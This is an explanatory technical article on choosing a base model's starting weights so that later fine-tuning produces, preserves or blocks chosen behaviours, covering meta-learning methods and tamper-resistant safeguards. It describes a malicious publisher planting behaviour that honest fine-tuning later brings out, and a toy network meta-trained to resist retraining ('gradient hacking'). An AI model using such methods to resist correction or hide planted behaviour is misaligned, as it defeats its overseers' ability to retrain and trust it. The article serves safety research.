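# Shaping a base model so that later fine-tuning produces chosen behaviours

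## What can be fixed before fine-tuning begins

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. Whoever runs an early stage can therefore influence the results of a later one. A developer might want a model to generalise in a particular way from a few ambiguous examples, to stay honest after a customer trains it further, or to remain ignorant of weapons chemistry after publication, even if a stranger tries to teach it. Shaping a base model means choosing its weights with such later training in mind. Here, "base model" means the model before whichever later training is being discussed, so a finished chatbot is a base model for a stranger who downloads it and trains it further.

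### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset. Many developers now add midtraining between the two, in which the model trains on selected or synthetic documents, usually mixed with more of the general text. The term has no standard definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use it for any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

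*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code along with the weights. The models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion in a stage devoted to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts fine-tuning at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining total. The institute's team already planned the early stages around the later ones. It put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare for fine-tuning, and judged candidate mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to fine-tuning. The aim was to improve skills such as mathematics and coding.

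Fine-tuning has two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation: the trainer supplies prompts with the desired answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses (the quantities that training drives down) side by side:

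- supervised: −E[log π(y|x)], with the answer y drawn from the supplied answers
- reinforcement: −E[A(x,y) log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the model's own output

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and A(x,y) is the answer's score relative to other answers to the same prompt. Either form can change all the weights or only a few. A common way to train fewer weights is the low-rank adapter, described in *LoRA* (2021). The trainer freezes the existing weights, adds small matrices to each layer and trains only those matrices. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

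The basic procedure underneath is gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss J would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇J(θₖ)

θₖ stands for all the weights after k steps, ∇J for the slope of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The formula needs a θ₀ to begin from. Those are the starting weights, the numbers in the model at the moment fine-tuning begins.

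### Fine-tuning as a map

A whole fine-tune is then a map from three inputs to one output:

θ_final = F(θ₀, D, s)

D is the data, including the scoring rule if there is one. The settings s cover the learning rate, the number of steps, the variant of gradient descent and the random order of the examples. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the whole pipeline this way, as nested maps with random weights at the centre. If D and s stay the same, an earlier stage can affect a later one only through θ₀, as Liu and colleagues point out for midtraining.

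In their experiments, the starting weights had a large effect on the loss after fine-tuning, and that effect depended heavily on how well the midtraining data matched the fine-tuning data. They midtrained a model of about a billion weights on several mixtures and then fine-tuned each version on Python code. A mixture with 20 per cent code lowered the loss after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888. Mixtures of mathematics, instructions, general knowledge or better web text changed it by at most 0.001.

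A learner's inductive bias is everything other than the data that leads it to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Researchers have mostly looked for it in a network's architecture. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, stress the starting weights instead. They cite earlier work in which a network with specially prepared starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random starting weights needed about 20,000.

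### An example with two weights

Take a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, which answers an input (x₁, x₂) with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The fine-tuning data consist of one example, input (1,1) with target 2. Let the loss be half the squared error:

J = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example perfectly, so the solutions form a line. The slope of J with respect to each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 2. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds the same amount to both weights, and w₁ − w₂ stays constant.

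If the weights start at (0,0), the model outputs 0 on the training input, where the correct output is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.2, 0.2). The error shrinks by a fifth at every step, and the weights settle at (1,1). If the weights start at (3,−3) instead, the model again outputs 0, but the first step moves the weights to (3.2, −2.8), and they settle at (4,−2). The loss is identical in the two runs at every step, so the training curves can't be used to tell them apart. Both trained models output 2 on the training input, but on the input (1,0), which neither was trained on, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 4.

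In general, training that starts at (a,b) gives the answer 1 + (a − b)/2 on input (1,0), so whoever picks the starting point can make that answer any number.

Then add a second training example, input (1,0) with target 1. The loss becomes

J = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + ½(w₁ − 1)²

The new example requires w₁ = 1, and the old one then requires w₂ = 1, so only one solution remains. The slope for w₁ now has an extra term, w₁ − 1, so the difference between the two weights can change. The loss is bowl-shaped, with its single lowest point at (1,1), and gradient descent with small steps reaches that point from anywhere. Both starts now end at (1,1), and both models output 1 on input (1,0), because the starting point affects the result only when the data allow more than one solution.

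The starting point does affect how long training takes to converge. With a learning rate of 0.1, after 20 steps the run from (0,0) outputs 1.08 on input (1,0) and the run from (3,−3) outputs 2.07. After 100 steps the outputs are 1.00 and 1.05. Someone who measured only at step 20 could easily mistake this delay for a lasting effect.

### From two weights to billions

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, prove the general version for linear models with more weights than examples. If gradient descent fits the data exactly under a loss such as the squared error, it ends at the solution nearest the starting weights in straight-line distance, whatever the step size. In the example, (4,−2) is the closest point to (3,−3) on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. This happens because each step is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights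 cannot move in any direction the inputs do not span. The result can fail for other training algorithms, such as natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to a local measure of distance and whose end point also depends on the step size. So the inductive bias lies partly in s, and a stranger who switches algorithm may get a different generalisation from the same weights and data.

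Language models are not linear. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) extends the nearest-solution result to a linearised network, which is a straight-line approximation of the original network around its starting weights. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that real networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, behave differently from linear models because training selects a data-dependent subset. For language models, the approximation is good in some fine-tunes and poor in others. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) make the approximation hold by penalising the distance the weights travel. Without the penalty, their upper bound on that distance grows in proportion to training time. The two-weight picture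 is therefore less trustworthy the longer and more aggressive the fine-tune.

An experiment on behaviour offers a closer parallel. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to say whether an image shows an even or an odd digit, and counted any even digit as a correct label for an even image. Many models solve this task equally well. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the parity, led to solutions close to the starting model's behaviour. Supervised training used labels from one arbitrary correct scheme and moved the network towards that scheme, however far it was from the starting model. The labels specified which correct solution to learn, while the reward did not, much as the second example does for the two weights. When the researchers instead chose the correct labels closest to the starting model, supervised training disturbed older knowledge even less than reinforcement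 learning did.

### Steering, persistence and blocking

Three different aims go under the name of shaping, and the map keeps them apart.

Steering means choosing the starting weights θ₀ so that later fine-tuning produces the chosen behaviour. The fine-tuning data fit several generalisations, and the starting weights determine which one the model learns, as the difference a − b does for input (1,0).

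For persistence, the aim is to keep a disposition that the base model already has through further training on something else. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as honesty or refusal of harmful requests. Something similar happens in the two-weight model. On input (1,−1) its answer is w₁ − w₂, so a model that starts at (3,−3) answers 6 both before and after fine-tuning on the single example. With the second example, the answer falls to 0.

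Blocking means that the model fails to learn a forbidden ability even when someone trains it on exactly that ability. No choice of (a,b) prevents the two-weight model from learning to answer 2 on input (1,1). Steering and persistence work where the fine-tuning data leaves the model's behaviour open, but blocking has to stop the model from learning what the data teaches. In a large network, the realistic hope is to make the unwanted training slow and expensive, or to make it ruin the model for other uses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defences can only make this laborious.

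The same safeguard can count as persistence or blocking, depending on the fine-tuning data. Keeping a model's refusals intact is persistence when a customer trains it on legal documents, but blocking when the customer trains it to comply with harmful requests.

### Who holds the data and the settings

A developer who controls the whole pipeline chooses θ₀, D and s. They can do a trial run of the actual fine-tune, inspect the result, and go back to an earlier stage if it is unsatisfactory. Instead of shaping the base model, they can also add the missing example to the fine-tuning data, which is simpler.

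A developer who publishes weights gives up control over D and s, because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and the publisher cannot take it back. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o when an April 2025 update turned out excessively flattering, but cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Anyone who downloads a model can easily switch off filters on its inputs and outputs, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Even users with no hostile intent can bring out harmful behaviour through harmless fine-tuning.

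A malicious publisher also controls only θ₀, but wants the later training to go wrong. The published model behaves well in every test, and an honest user's fine-tuning then brings out the behaviour the publisher planted. Open-weight models often pass through many hands, and Casper and colleagues warn that such supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger).

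### On average, or in the worst case

A claim that shaping works "reliably" can mean two things. Let L(θ) measure how far a finished model falls short of the aim. Average-case control looks for starting weights that make

E₍D,s₎~P [ L(F(θ₀, D, s)) ]

small, where P is a distribution over the fine-tunes one expects. Worst-case control looks for starting weights that make

max₍D,s₎∈A L(F(θ₀, D, s))

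small, where A contains every fine-tune that anyone might run.

Suppose that nine in ten users fine-tune the two-weight model on input (1,1) alone, and the tenth adds the second example. Starting the weights at (3,−3) produces the answer 4 on input (1,0) for nine users in ten. In the worst case, when the user adds the second example, no start produces that answer, because one contrary example determines the output whatever the starting weights. Experiments are needed to find out how little contrary data is enough to override the starting weights of a language model.

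Meta-training adjusts a model's starting weights according to how the model behaves after a simulated fine-tune. In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) point out that a method which minimises the average loss can do arbitrarily badly on rare or difficult tasks. They instead minimise the largest loss over a finite list of training tasks. Their guarantee for new tasks covers mixtures of the listed tasks, but an attacker could choose a task outside those mixtures. Performance can drop sharply even on tasks that differ only modestly from the training tasks. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained small networks on arithmetic with odd moduli (remainders after division by odd numbers) and tested them on even ones. With 20 examples to learn from, one network's error rose from 0.123 to 0.873.

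An average can be estimated from a sample of fine-tunes, but finding the maximum takes a search in which each candidate requires a training run, and a search that finds no failure may have missed one. The problem is harder because the attacker moves second. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who commits to a defence before release and an attacker who then studies the released weights and chooses the data, objective, algorithm and length of training.

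The set A also needs a limit, because an attacker with unlimited resources could ignore the published weights and train a new model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, exclude attackers who spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, and give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if safety stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. But their training objective is an expectation over sampled attacks, and their headline comparison averages over up to 26 attacks. The average can be high even if one attack succeeds completely, and one is enough to defeat the safeguards of an open-weight model, because whoever finds it can share the altered weights.

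The malicious publisher has the easier task, because the attack succeeds even if the planted behaviour emerges in only half of all honest fine-tunes. The attacker therefore needs only average-case control. Users do not know the behaviour is there, so they have no reason to pick the data that would remove it.

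## Training a model through simulated fine-tuning

A developer who can roughly predict later fine-tuning can prepare the starting weights for it by meta-training, which means training the model through simulated fine-tunes. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the standard procedure, MAML, to produce networks that learn a new task quickly from a handful of examples. The procedure only needs a score for the fine-tuned model, so a developer can also use a score that rewards a chosen disposition or ignorance of a given topic.

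### The two loops

One round of MAML has four steps:

1. Pick a few tasks from a collection. A task is one possible fine-tune, with its own data and loss.
2. For each task, copy the starting weights θ and run k steps of fine-tuning on the copy. This is the inner loop.
3. Score the fine-tuned copy, whose weights are now θ′, on separate data.
4. Work out how the score would change if the starting weights moved slightly, average this over the tasks, and move θ a little in the direction that improves the score. This is the outer loop. The copies are then of no further use.

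Over many rounds θ moves towards a minimum of

E_task [ L_score(θ′) ]

which is the average-case objective from the previous section, with a short inner loop in place of the real fine-tune.

Finn and colleagues tried this on sine waves of varying height and phase. The inner loop took one step on ten points of a wave. After fine-tuning on new points from only one half of the input range, the network still predicted the curve in the other half. A network trained on the same waves without an inner loop could not do this.

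Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, explain the difference with a version in which every phase is equally likely. The waves then average to zero everywhere, so ordinary joint training, which minimises the average loss over all tasks without an inner loop, produces a network that outputs zero. MAML's starting network also outputs roughly zero, but after fine-tuning it generalises differently from the jointly trained network.

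### The gradient of a fine-tune

The hard part is step 4. Suppose the inner loop takes a single step of size α:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ)

Now shift the starting weights by a small amount δ. This moves θ′ by δ directly, but it also changes the slope used in the step. The change in slope is Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It records how each component of the slope changes as each weight moves. In total θ′ moves by δ − αHδ, or (I − αH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix I − αH is the Jacobian of the step, and the chain rule gives

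∇_θ L_score(θ′) = (I − αH) ∇L_score(θ′)

With k steps there are k such matrices multiplied together, each with the Hessian at that point of the inner loop.

The Jacobian multiplies a shift in a direction of curvature h by 1 − αh. In the two-weight model of the previous section, with one training example and a learning rate α of 0.1, the curvature is 2 when both weights rise together and 0 when one rises as the other falls. After 20 steps, about 1 per cent of a shift in the first direction remains, while a shift in the second is unchanged. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) treats this fading as a defect of long inner loops, because it leaves little gradient for the outer loop. The fading matters less for steering, where the developer wants to influence what the fine-tuning data leave undetermined.

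For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries. The computer never writes it out because it only needs the product of H with a vector, which takes about as much computation as one more backward pass through the network. Memory is the bigger problem, because the calculation runs backwards through the inner loop and needs the intermediate results of every step. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small four-layer image network filled a 12 GB graphics card at about 16 inner steps.

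Finn and colleagues also tried first-order MAML, a shortcut that leaves out the Jacobian. It applies the slope of the score at θ′ to θ, as if θ and θ′ were the same point.

### Two tasks and three starting points

A model with a single weight x shows what the Jacobian contributes. It is trained on two equally likely tasks, each with loss a(x − c)²/2. Task A has a = 1 and c = 0, and task B has a = 4 and c = 1. The curvature is a, so task B's loss is steeper and gradient descent solves it faster. The inner loop is one gradient descent step with step size 0.2.

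That step multiplies the distance to the solution by 1 − 0.2a, which is 0.8 for task A and 0.2 for task B. Each method settles where the pulls of the two tasks cancel, but the methods weight the pulls differently:

| Method | Pull towards a task's solution | Task A | Task B | Starting x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | a | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| First-order MAML | a(1 − 0.2a) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
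| Full MAML | a(1 − 0.2a)² | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

For full MAML, 0.64x = 0.16(1 − x), so x = 0.2. One factor of 1 − 0.2a appears because the method measures the slope after the inner step, which has already covered most of the distance to task B's solution. The second factor comes from the Jacobian. Moving the start by one unit moves the result by 0.8 on task A but only 0.2 on task B. The full method therefore starts near the solution to task A, the slower task, and relies on the inner step to get close to task B's.

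After that step, the two losses total 0.208 from the joint start, 0.100 from the first-order start and 0.064 from the full method's start. Before the step, the order is reversed, with a total loss of 0.40 at the joint start and 1.30 at the full method's start.

The same pattern holds for more complicated models. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, note that the best start for later training lies closer to tasks that gradient descent finds hard. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, derive the weights a(1 − αa)² in matrix form for linear regression with plenty of data per task. They also work out when the inner loop is worth its cost. The error left by joint training, divided by the error left by MAML, is roughly

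1 + R²/r

where R is the distance between the centre of the slow tasks' solutions and the centre of the fast tasks' solutions, and r is the spread of the slow tasks' solutions. The formula assumes that the slow tasks are much slower than the fast ones, though not hopelessly slow. If all the expected fine-tunes run at similar speeds, or the slow ones pull in scattered directions, joint training does nearly as well for far less computation.

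### Cheaper versions

Finn and colleagues found that leaving out the Jacobian barely changed accuracy on photographs. On Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network has to sort images into five new classes after seeing one example of each, the first-order version scored 48.07 per cent and the full method 48.70, with a margin of error near 1.8 points. They suggest the difference was small because networks of ReLU units are close to linear locally, so most second derivatives are near zero. Leaving out the Jacobian also made the network computation about a third faster.

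Nichol and colleagues offer another explanation. They expand the outer gradient for small inner steps and find two main terms. The first is the gradient of joint training. The second moves the weights towards a point where a step on one batch of a task's data also reduces the loss on another batch from the same task, which makes fine-tuning generalise within the task. First-order MAML keeps half of the second term, because that half comes from measuring the gradient after the inner steps.

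But the shortcut can settle at the wrong point, as it does at 0.5 in the example. Fallah and colleagues prove that in general it cannot reduce the slope of the true objective below a level proportional to the inner step size times the spread of the tasks' gradients. The error is therefore negligible when the simulated fine-tunes take small steps or the tasks have similar gradients. They also give a version that avoids second derivatives and still converges. It estimates H times a vector from the difference between two gradients taken a short distance apart along that vector. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) applies this method to language models and limits the computation by moving only the weights of a low-rank adapter.

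Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, is simpler still. It runs the inner loop and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards wherever the copy ended up:

θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ)

Reptile needs no separate scoring data. With one inner step it is the same as joint training, so in the example it settles at 0.8. With five steps it settles at about 0.60, and with very many it approaches 0.5, halfway between the two solutions. Reptile can make the simulated tasks easier to learn, but without a separate score, the developer cannot use it to train for some other behaviour after fine-tuning.

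Rajeswaran and colleagues keep the Jacobian but avoid going back through the steps. Their inner loop minimises the training loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² for moving away from the start. At the minimum the slopes cancel:

∇L_train(θ′) + λ(θ′ − θ) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives the Jacobian of the whole inner loop, (I + H/λ)⁻¹, with H evaluated at the end point. Because the Jacobian depends only on the end point, memory use stays constant however many steps the inner loop takes, and any optimiser will do. The formula holds only if the inner loop reaches the minimum and the fine-tuner applies the penalty, and an ordinary user of a published model has no reason to apply it.

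Rajeswaran and colleagues compare all four methods on Mini-ImageNet and on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters:

| Method | Memory as inner steps increase | Omniglot, 20 characters, one example each | Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, one example each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAML | grows in proportion | 95.8% | 48.7% |
| First-order MAML | constant | 89.4% | 48.1% |
| Reptile | constant | 89.4% | 50.0% |
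| Implicit gradients (better variant) | constant | 96.2% | 49.3% |

The differences on Mini-ImageNet are mostly within the margin of error. On Omniglot, dropping the Jacobian lowers the score by more than six points, so the Mini-ImageNet result does not show that the shortcut is always safe.

### Simulating longer fine-tunes

Real fine-tunes of language models take hundreds or thousands of steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, compute exact gradients through runs of that length. Their term "metagradient" means the gradient of a trained model's score with respect to any continuous training choice, such as each example's weight or the learning rate at each step.

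Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves memory by repeating computation. It splits the training run into b segments and saves only the state at the start of each. When the backward calculation reaches a segment, the algorithm reruns training from the saved state, splitting the segment again if it is still too long. Each rerun must match the original run exactly, so all randomness must be fixed in advance. For T steps, REPLAY stores about b·log_b(T) states and runs the training 1 + log_b(T) times. A fine-tune of 1,024 steps would need about 20 saved states and 11 runs with b = 2, or 64 states and 3 runs with b = 32.

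Each backward step also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one, and the fast specialised software for attention layers does not support these steps. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) reorganises the differentiation so that such calculations need up to ten times less memory and 25 per cent less running time.

Even an exact gradient can be useless if tiny changes to the training set-up alter the result erratically. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training recipes often gave infinite metagradients for this reason. They tested variants of a small image network and picked those whose results changed smoothly. Wider layers, a scaled-down final output and a different position for the normalisation layers all helped, though they slightly reduced accuracy. A developer can choose a smooth recipe for simulated fine-tuning, but has no control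 over the recipe other people use when they later fine-tune the model.

The largest models in these experiments had two billion weights. In one experiment, the team used metagradients to select fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small open-weight language model, and raised its score on a set of reasoning tasks from 35.2 to 36.7 per cent. None of the experiments optimised starting weights. The backward calculation ends at the initial state, so it can produce the gradient for those weights with almost no extra computation, but a developer would need that gradient very many times. Nichol and colleagues took 100,000 outer steps to train a small network on Mini-ImageNet, whereas Engstrom and colleagues took 50 to tune a learning-rate schedule. Computing one exact gradient through a long fine-tune of a two-billion-weight model is now practical, but computing 100,000 of them probably is not.

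More recent work reduces the computation needed by optimising training data instead of starting weights. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn how much weight each training example should get. They split a run into at most 20 segments and update the example weights after each one, which reduces the computation in proportion to the number of segments. Looking only one or a few steps ahead did significantly worse. Example weights learned on a model with half a billion parameters also improved models of up to seven billion. Starting weights can't be reused in this way, because a larger model has different weights. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) goes further and trains a generator to write new training data that give a model chosen properties. A developer could use either approach to shape a base model through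 its training documents.

### What to simulate

In the worked example, the best start depends heavily on the simulated settings. The start at 0.2 is best for one step of size 0.2. If the user takes a step of 0.5, that start gives a total loss of 1.285, while the joint start gives 0.160. With a step of 0.05, the losses are 0.84 and 0.34. A developer who doesn't know the user's settings should therefore vary learning rates, step counts and optimisers across simulated fine-tunes. MAML can tolerate a mismatch in settings better than this example suggests. Finn and colleagues prepared sine-wave networks for a single step, and the networks kept improving with more steps.

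The developer chooses training data that represents the fine-tunes they expect, and a set of prompts for computing the score. Collins and colleagues stress the importance of tasks the model learns slowly, because the inner loop helps most on those. The scoring data should not overlap with the inner loop's training data. When Nichol and colleagues let the two overlap in first-order MAML, accuracy fell markedly, probably because the gradient on examples the network has just fitted contains little information. Reinforcement learning takes more computation to simulate than imitation, because the updated model must generate new output for each inner step. Finn and colleagues used 20 to 40 trials per step to train simulated robots.

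Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, illustrate these choices with a language model that has a billion weights. They tried to make a single fine-tuning step on a passage have the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt, and partly succeeded. The inner loop was one step of plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, yet a batch of 16 examples nearly filled an 80 GB graphics card. They also tried low-rank adapters in the inner loop, the natural choice if users will train adapters too.

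The outer gradients varied so much that Zhang and colleagues had to cap their size aggressively, which is called clipping. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) gives a theoretical reason. The slope of the MAML objective can change faster where the objective is steeper, so an outer step that is safe at one point may be far too large at another.

The score only measures the model after fine-tuning, so the model's ordinary ability has to be protected separately. Zhang and colleagues add a general language-modelling loss, measured on the starting weights, to the outer objective. In the example, including the loss from before fine-tuning with a weight of 0.1 moves the starting point from 0.2 to 0.43. That loss falls from 1.30 to 0.74, while the loss after fine-tuning rises only from 0.064 to 0.085.

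Starting weights can overfit to the simulated fine-tunes, just as a model can overfit to its training examples. The developer should therefore keep some datasets, optimisers and step counts out of meta-training and use them for testing at the end. Zhang and colleagues saw substantial overfitting after one pass through their data, and the networks that Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on odd moduli did badly on even ones.

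### A network that cannot learn a sine curve

MAML's outer loop normally rewards fast learning, but it can equally reward failure to learn. Quintin Pope tried this on a toy problem, described in the LessWrong forum post *Meta learning to gradient hack* (2021). Pope wanted a network that outputs the constant 1 and keeps doing so after someone trains it to output sin(x).

The network had four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Each inner loop trained it on the sine curve for 70 to 120 steps. The outer loss measured how far the network's output was from 1 after this training, and Pope added the same measurement before the inner loop so that the network would start out near the right answer. Meta-training ran for 100,000 cycles and was erratic, with losses spiking into the hundreds of thousands.

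An ordinary network with random starting weights began to bend towards the sine curve within 10 steps. The meta-trained network's output stayed a flat line for all 70 steps of the test, though the line sank from about 1.68 to about 1. It had started too high by roughly the amount that training would lower it.

Pope first attributed the resistance to enormous weights, some above 100,000, which would make normal training steps too small to matter. After commenters asked about other training settings, Pope retrained the network with a learning rate 10,000 times higher for 10,000 steps, with an optimiser that changes weights by relative amounts, and with a penalty that brought the weights back to roughly normal size. The network still did not learn the curve, which ruled out the first explanation.

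Pope found the real cause by looking at the activations. All the units in the last hidden layer received negative inputs, whatever the value of x. A ReLU unit's output and slope are both zero for negative inputs, so no information about x reached the output and no gradient reached the hidden layers. Training could change only the output bias, a single number added at the end. The figures fit this explanation. Pope's loss was the absolute error, whose slope is 1 while the output lies above the whole curve, so 70 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 lower the bias by about 0.7.

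The trick protects only a constant function, as the commenter leogao pointed out. For the output to depend on x, some units in the last layer must be active for some inputs, and active units also pass gradient back. The constant itself can still change, since longer training on the sine curve would move it further towards zero. With the last layer off, the network cannot learn any other curve either, so the resistance is not selective. Anyone with access to the weights could find the dead layer by inspecting the activations, and reset it.

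A useful safeguard has to block one ability in a network that still uses its layers for everything else. Tamper-resistant training tries to do this in language models with the same two loops. Pope began the corresponding toy experiment, in which a network starts as a sine curve and has to resist becoming a constant, but posted no results in the thread.

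## Meta-training a model to learn chosen lessons from later updates

In theory, a network's starting weights can determine what it learns from a single gradient step. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, treat a learning procedure as a rule that takes some training examples and a new input and returns an answer. They prove that a deep enough network with suitable starting weights can approximate any continuous rule of this kind after one step of ordinary gradient descent. The rule's answer does not have to agree with the labels in the examples, so with the right starting weights, training a network on one answer could teach it the opposite.

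### What one step can teach

A model with a single weight w can learn to output the opposite of the label it is trained on. On the input 1 it outputs w − 2w³, which is 0 at the starting weight w = 0. A fine-tuner then trains it on the label 1, with half the squared error as the loss. Near w = 0 the output rises with w, so gradient descent increases w. With a step size of 1, one step moves w to 1, well past the peak of the curve, and the output becomes −1. In the same way, training on the label −1 produces the output 1.

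The trick fails with other settings. With a step size of 0.1, the output moves to 0.098, towards the label, and further steps bring it to about 0.27. With a step size of 1, a second step takes the output from −1 to 1,449.

Finn and Levine's construction does something similar in a deep network. A single training example changes each weight matrix only by a column multiplied by a row of numbers, which can't store much. N successive matrices can store N such changes, which is enough to record the example if N is large. The final layers output zero before the update, and afterwards they compute the chosen answer from the stored example and the new input.

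The proof has several conditions:

- The network must be deep. The proof rounds the inputs to a grid and uses a separate layer for every pair of training input and new input, so telling 100 inputs apart would take about 10,000 layers. Finn and Levine call this "simple though inefficient" and expect that better constructions exist.
- The learning rate must not be zero. The derivation also assumes that it is small enough to ignore its square, mainly for simplicity.
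- The gradient of the loss must reveal the label. The squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, both meet this condition. The absolute error does not, because its slope shows only whether the output is too high or too low.
- With several examples, the rule cannot depend on their order, because the step averages their gradients. If the labels are continuous, no two examples may share an input.

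Finn and Levine set the weights by hand, and their proof gives no reason to expect that an outer loop, which relies on gradient descent, would find such weights. The proof also covers only one step at a known learning rate. That rate appears in the formula for the updated output, so a user who changes it may get a different answer. Guarantees about the results of meta-training need narrower assumptions. *How Finetuning Allows for Effective Metalearning* proves such a guarantee for a method like MAML, but assumes that all the tasks need roughly the same internal representation.

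Finn and Levine's results on extra training steps are more encouraging. They meta-trained a network to tell 20 handwritten characters apart after five steps on one example of each. The network kept its accuracy on new images when they ran 100 steps, while a network with random starting weights fitted the 20 examples perfectly but did badly on new images. In this experiment, the labels taught the lesson the developer wanted. If the labels contradict the chosen lesson, each further step trains the model away from it.

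### Distilling a chosen bias

To give a network a particular inductive bias, a developer has to express that bias as a collection of simulated fine-tunes. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, do this in three steps, which they call inductive bias distillation:

1. Write the bias down as a probability distribution over tasks. Theirs is a distribution over artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". Languages with short definitions are more probable.
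2. Draw many languages from the distribution, and draw strings from each language.
3. Meta-train a network on them with MAML, treating each language as one task.

They tested the meta-trained network on 56 languages kept out of meta-training. It needed about as few examples as a Bayesian program, which searches explicitly through possible definitions and weighs each by its prior probability. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days. The larger gap that Bencomo and colleagues cite, 100 examples against roughly 20,000, came from an earlier version of the method.

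McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on English, using 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point. With the full dataset, the meta-trained network reached 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, a negligible difference. As in the two-weight model, training on plentiful data had mostly removed the effect of the starting weights. With a much smaller network and one thirty-second of the data, the gap was larger, at 51.2 and 57.4.

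The bias still showed where the English data provided little evidence. The artificial languages contained a lot of repetition, and the meta-trained network handled deeply nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen" better than the ordinary network did. It also more strongly expected sentences to repeat. The meta-trained network scored slightly higher on one broad grammar test, but the difference disappeared when McCoy and Griffiths removed the questions about nesting. So the distilled bias mostly affected the phenomena it was designed for.

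They also tried ordinary pretraining instead of meta-training, but it did not work well for this purpose. Their networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Distillation worked less well with transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, probably because transformers are worse at some of the patterns in the artificial languages.

### Starting weights against architecture

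Bencomo and colleagues asked how far starting weights can make up for an unsuitable architecture. They meta-trained 430 networks of four kinds, using a variant of MAML that also learns a separate learning rate for every weight. On a task where the networks had to infer a concept from five labelled objects, networks without meta-training reached 63.5 to 73.4 per cent accuracy after 200 steps, depending on architecture and input format. Meta-trained networks reached 82.3 to 85.8 per cent after a single step.

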